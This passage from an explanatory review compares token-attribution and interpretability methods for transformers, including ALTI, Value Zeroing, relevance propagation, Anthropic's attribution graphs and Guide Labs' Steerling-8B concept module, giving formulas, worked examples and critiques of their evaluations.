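| Attention weights, residual counted as half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
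| Lengths of weighted vectors | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Also the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Also the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Also the second normalization | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Adding the first normalization captured more of the layer's computation but eliminated the correlation, which returned only when the second was added too. Including more of the computation therefore does not always bring a method closer to the chosen standard.

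Modarressi and colleagues' use of these correlations as evidence of faithfulness is circular. If the gradient score is a reliable standard, nobody needs GlobEnc, an irony Bastings and Filippova had noted in similar tests of attention. If it is unreliable, a high correlation may only mean that GlobEnc has the same faults. Modarressi and colleagues object that gradient methods are slow, and report that gradient-based maps of 256 sentences took about two hours, compared with five seconds for all their other maps. But the two-hour figure is for maps between the hidden states of successive layers, which take far more computation than the gradient score in the table.

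*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also questions this standard, because different gradient methods disagree with one another. It tested GlobEnc on BERT by blanking out words in a grammar task. GlobEnc's scores had almost no correlation with the effect of removing words (−0.01 before task-specific training and −0.09 after it), although they had closely matched the gradient score on a different task.

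### ALTI

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to measuring a contribution by its length. A few dimensions of BERT's vectors have extremely large values, which dominate the length, and the length also ignores direction. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each contribution is to the result. If $T_j$ is token $j$'s contribution to the vector $y$ after attention, the residual connection and the first normalization, its score is

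$$c_j=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-T_j\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-T_k\rVert_1\big)},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI then multiplies the tables of scores across layers.

Suppose two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−1, 1), so that $y$ is (2, 1). Measured by length, the first token gets 68 percent of the credit and the second gets 32 percent. In ALTI's formula, the distances from $y$ are 2 and 3, and $\lVert y\rVert_1$ is 3, so the first token gets all the credit. The formula gives less weight to contributions that point away from the result, even though removing them would change the result. This is a drawback for studying negation, where one word works against another.

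ALTI nonetheless did well in erasure tests. For BERT on IMDb reviews, removing the tokens ALTI ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.308, compared with 0.214 for the best gradient method, 0.207 for GlobEnc and 0.090 for rollout. On film-review sentences, ALTI reached 0.317, while GlobEnc, at 0.174, did worse than all the gradient methods. ALTI was also best, or tied for best, at choosing tokens that preserved the prediction on their own, in all three models and on all four datasets. These results support using ALTI to rank tokens, but the method leaves out the feed-forward block, so it can't show what happens to the tokens' contributions there.

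### Value Zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposed Value Zeroing to include the whole layer. It sets the value vectors of one token to zero in every head, runs the rest of the layer and compares the new output with the original:

$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\big(h_i^{\text{new}},\ h_i^{\text{new}}\text{ with } v_j=0\big).$$

Because the comparison uses the layer's final output, it includes both normalizations and the feed-forward block. The queries and keys are left unchanged, so removing a token's content does not alter the attention weights. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of that content but omits any effect the token has on where other positions attend.

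The paper tested Value Zeroing on sentences in which one word determines the form of a masked word. In "The pictures of Martha [masked] not disgust Anne", the missing word is "do" because "pictures" is plural. Raw attention weights gave the decisive words less prominence than random scores did, while Value Zeroing gave them more than any other method designed for single layers. To compare whole networks, the paper multiplied the tables across layers and correlated the scores with the effect of blanking out each word. Value Zeroing reached 0.26 before task-specific training and 0.31 after it, compared with 0.17 and 0.19 for ALTI. Value Zeroing's correlations were the highest in the comparison, but they are still low.

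Another test measured whether the scores rise in the layers where the masked position's vector contains more information about singular and plural. The correlation was about 0.65 for Value Zeroing and between −0.77 and −1.00 for gradient methods. This result is the basis for the paper's objection to using gradients for single layers. A more charitable explanation is that a gradient taken at a deep layer measures how much the output still depends on the vector at "pictures". That dependence should fall once attention has copied the relevant information to the masked position, even if the copying was essential.

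Like the norm-based maps, Value Zeroing measures only the size of a change, so it does not show whether a word reverses an adjective or emphasizes it. Multiplying the tables across layers treats every change as a positive share, as rollout does.

### Saliency from later layers

Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, returned to gradients but took them at a hidden layer instead of at the embeddings. They argue that later layers hold the information most relevant to a classification, while earlier ones add details about word order and grammar. Using a hidden layer brings back the labelling problem, because a hidden state no longer corresponds to a single word.

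Their solution uses the part of the pretrained model that guesses masked words. Given the hidden state $h_i$ at position $i$, this part assigns a probability $D_{ti}$ to each token $t$ of the input. The token's score for class $c$ is then

$$s_t=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i D_{ti}\; h_i\cdot\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial h_i}\Big).$$

The method assigns a position's gradient × input score to whichever words the position's vector resembles. It assumes that a component trained to decode the last layer can also decode the middle ones, and that training on the classification task has not changed the vectors much.

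Hou and Castanon revealed the words of masked film-review sentences in order of importance and measured accuracy as they went. Accuracy averaged 0.867 with scores from layer 7 of RoBERTa, 0.797 with the same kind of gradient score at the embeddings, and 0.748 with a random order. They also hid the least important words first, a test where lower is better, and layer 7 had 0.609 against 0.713. On news stories, the best layer did slightly worse than integrated gradients and Shapley values when words were revealed, and much worse when they were hidden.

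They picked the layers with the best results, which favours their method. The comparison with other explanation methods on film reviews is also uneven, because those methods were applied to a larger version of RoBERTa. The comparison with gradients at the embeddings is fairer, since both used the same model. It supports the idea that later layers give a better ranking for this task, but the scores leave out everything that happened before the chosen layer.

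### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score. It divides the score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that fed into it, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the tokens. The total remains the same at every layer. Bach and colleagues introduced the idea for image classifiers in 2015. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers but stopped at the attention heads, because the aim was to measure how much each head contributed.

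A weighted sum is easy to divide, since each input can receive relevance in proportion to what it added. Multiplications and nonlinear functions need special rules. Ali and colleagues restored most of the lost relevance by treating attention weights and the divisor in normalization as constants. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that such early versions did not pass relevance through the nonlinear function of the feed-forward block. The usual rule for that function is to pass the relevance on unchanged.

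AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, applies rules of this kind to attention, normalization and nonlinear functions. As *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains, an efficient version needs only one backward pass: it multiplies the input by a gradient with modified local derivatives. The feed-forward block shows what the modification does. Let a unit receive the total $S$ and output $\phi(S)$, and let $g$ be the modified gradient at its output. If the relevance stays the same on both sides of the function, the gradient at its input must be

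$$g_S=\frac{\phi(S)}{S}\,g .$$

Kobayashi and colleagues obtained the same factor, $\phi(S)/S$, with integrated gradients. The ordinary gradient would use the slope $\phi'(S)$ instead.

In the earlier example, a unit received +3 from "interesting" and −2 from "not" and output 1, so relevance propagation divides a relevance of 1 into +3 and −2. If "not" contributed −4 instead, the total would be −1 and the unit would output 0. Neither word would then receive any relevance through the unit, although deleting "not" would raise its output to 3. A network could represent "not interesting" by switching off a unit for praise in this way, and relevance propagation would miss that step.

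Later papers address other gaps. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines conflicts between propagated scores and the effects of leaving words out. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) identifies positional attribution as missing, since part of an embedding's relevance belongs to its position vector. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to individual operations instead of layers, following the graph of calculations that the software records while the network runs. This makes the method easier to use with new network designs.

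Relevance propagation also scores every unit on the way to the tokens. A researcher can use these scores to find the layer in which relevance moves from the position of "interesting" to the classification token, but not to determine what the units represent.

Comparisons with human markings can't settle which of these methods describes the computation best. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, trained a small network to convert BERT's last-layer attention weights into scores that match the words people marked as important. On three tasks, its F1 scores ranged from 0.398 to 0.473, higher than those of all thirteen methods it was compared with, several of which are based on relevance propagation. On hate speech, it scored 0.473, compared with 0.391 for a method that combines relevance propagation with attention gradients. The results show that attention weights can help predict human markings,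 which is evidence of plausibility. The network also had an advantage, because it could mark a different number of words in each text, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead tried to identify what the network represents between the input and the output. A single unit in a feed-forward block often responds to many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. They therefore trained a separate network to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks using units called features, of which only about a hundred are active at each position. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or an instruction to produce a certain letter next.

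This network is called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature receives the hidden state at one layer, becomes active if its input exceeds a threshold, and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these features replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of the test prompts. These were all prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

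To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the real feed-forward outputs and the reconstructed ones, and fix the attention weights and the normalization's divisors at their actual values. The altered network then reproduces the original output exactly. They draw it as an attribution graph, with features, input tokens and reconstruction errors as nodes. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

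$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source. The factor $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the later feature's input with respect to that activity, with all the original network's nonlinear parts held constant. This is gradient × input again, but between two features instead of between a word and the final output. Because everything between the features is now linear, the contributions add up exactly to the later feature's input.

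In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". A good heatmap would mark "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". The graph also shows intermediate steps. Features for each of these words contribute to features for producing the word's first letter in the right place, and those contribute to a feature for producing "DAG". Other features represent that the text is partway through an acronym that already has its N.

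The features' thresholds make interactions possible. As an invented example, suppose the features for the letters D, A and G contribute 2, 1.5 and 1.5 to the "DAG" feature, whose threshold is 4. All three together are enough to activate it, but no two are. A reader needs to know the threshold as well as the three contributions to see this.

Much of the computation is missing from the graph. A reconstruction error can contribute to later features, but the graph cannot show where the error came from. The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20 percent. The pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

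The added error terms guarantee that the graph matches the network's output exactly. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this match does not show that the graph describes the original network's mechanism. To check whether it does, they changed the activity of a feature and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. The effects generally agreed qualitatively with the predictions, with some deviations. These experiments are stronger evidence than the match.

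The graph's largest omission is attention. Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. In the acronym graph, "National" had hardly any influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affected where the model attended.

### Why attention went where it did

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap four months later. An attention score is a product of two hidden states, one at the position that receives information and one at the position that supplies it. If each hidden state is approximately a sum of feature vectors, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

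$$s\approx\sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\;u_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,v_j .$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity and $u_i$ the vector of a feature at the receiving position, and $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the same quantities for a feature at the supplying position. The largest terms show which pairs of features raised the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to a connection in the graph.

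The method fills a gap in the account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completes the French sentence "Le contraire de 'petit' est" with "grand". The earlier graph had connected features for "small" directly to features for "large", with no explanation for the reversal. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries this connection. The attention weights only scale what a head's value and output matrices produce, so these matrices must at least help turn "small" into "large". An attention heatmap could show a high weight on "petit" but not this change of meaning.

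The heads' attention scores depended partly on features for "opposite" at the receiving position and on features for adjectives at the supplying position. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict "petit" itself and French words with similar meanings, such as "faible". Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but weaker effect. The evidence in this case covers which vectors interacted, why the heads attended to a word, and how its meaning changed.

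In another case, the model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph showed only that the information came from "Sally". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the relevant heads' keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they fixed the attention of the others. They therefore suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later one takes over. A head can thus look unimportant when it is removed on its own, because another replaces it.

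The formula explains an attention score but not the final weight, which also depends on the scores of every other position. A position can receive the most weight because the others have low scores, and researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues also leave out how the model uses word order to choose between several names.

The number of routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. With 12 heads and a residual connection in each layer, for example, there are 13 routes through one layer and 2,197 through three. To avoid this growth, the later graphs connect only adjacent layers, using features of the hidden states at every layer, which come from a type of network called a sparse autoencoder. The feed-forward blocks are then no longer linear, as they were in the earlier graphs, so the contributions through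 them are gradient estimates that may hold only for the prompt being analyzed.

The table compares what the methods recover.

| Method | Value vectors | Feed-forward blocks | Interactions | Reasons for attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout and flow | No | No | No | No |
| GlobEnc and ALTI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Value Zeroing | Yes | Only as the size of a change | No | No |
| Layer saliency | Combined in a gradient | Combined in a gradient | No | No |
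| Relevance propagation | Yes | By a fixed rule | No | No |
| Attribution graphs | Yes | Approximated by features | Partly | No |
| Graphs with attention scores | Yes | By gradients | Partly | Partly |

Another way to include attention is to replace the attention layers as well. In 2025, Anthropic described multitoken transcoders in its Transformer Circuits Thread. These imitate an attention layer with features that each use their own combination of heads. Kamath and colleagues considered them but found that the reconstruction errors accumulated across layers.

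In 2026, the Transformer Circuits Thread published an analysis of an attention head that connects the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" in a poem. The head uses features for the sound at the end of a line, whereas an ordinary copying head matches identical tokens. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that researchers still lack tools for explaining why a model attends to a token. Their method finds small sets of directions in queries and keys whose alignment produces high attention scores.

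The features are also in dispute. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds produced different features. Random versions of the autoencoders also matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including tests that edit features to change the output. If this holds more widely, a successful edit is weak evidence that a feature is a natural unit of the network's computation. Still, the French example is harder to dismiss than a general test score because it depends on a specific prediction about which heads and features matter.

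### Training models for faithful attribution

All the methods so far try to explain a network after training. In August 2026, Guide Labs argued in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that training should instead make the explanations reliable. The proposal defines faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement means that the explanation predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the output score and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change predicted from the explanation, then

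$$\big|\Delta\ell-\widehat{\Delta\ell}\big|\le\xi$$

for some small tolerance $\xi$. Validity means that training prepared the model for changes of this kind. Gradients can fail the first condition because they describe tiny changes, and erasure tests can fail the second because most models never learn what a missing word means.

Guide Labs built these conditions into Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. Just before the output, a concept module splits the last hidden state into three parts:

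$$\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon .$$

The first part, $\hat k$, is a weighted sum of vectors for more than 33,000 concepts with names and descriptions, such as a topic or a tone. The second, $\hat u$, is a similar sum for about three times as many concepts that the model learned without labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Since the output layer is linear, each token's score is the sum of the three parts' contributions, and removing a concept's contribution at this point changes the score by exactly the predicted amount.

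The known and unknown concepts together account for 87.6 percent of the size of the output scores, and the remainder accounts for 12.4 percent. The 87.6 percent does not measure how much of a prediction people can understand, because it includes the unknown concepts, which have no labels. Guide Labs kept the remainder because leaving it out of smaller trial models reduced performance too much, although doing so raised the concepts' share to 100 percent.

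Steerling's training shows why validity matters. Adding a concept's vector to the hidden states should make the model write about that concept. After the main phase of training, about a third of the sampled concepts did not become active however strongly their vectors were added, which Guide Labs attributes to the model never having encountered such additions. Further training, some of it with added concepts, raised the average score for expressing the intended concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2.

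The evidence is weaker for the scores of input words. The definition calls for replacing each word with the mask token and measuring the change in output, which satisfies validity because the model was trained on masked texts. In practice, Guide Labs instead uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline, and these scores need not satisfy agreement. In the earlier example of a product of two inputs, integrated gradients gave each input only half of the change that removing it causes. The proposal's four measures of interpretability all concern the concepts, so they don't test the word scores.

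On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent, while six other open models of similar size ranged from 48.2 percent for Llama 2 to 67.3 percent for OLMo 2. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training and differed in data and design, so the gap does not measure how much the concept module lowers scores.

A more controlled experiment compared smaller models trained with and without the module. Guide Labs reports that the module caused a small, fixed shift in how performance improves with computation, and that there was no penalty that grew with model size. The smallest models are a poor guide to the module's effect on performance in larger ones, because it makes up 89 percent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent in Steerling.

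Guide Labs does not claim to explain every part of the model. The concept module receives the hidden state only after the last transformer layer, when the network has already combined "not" with "interesting". The concept scores can show that the combined result contributes to a negative word in the output, but the layers that produced this result are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer.
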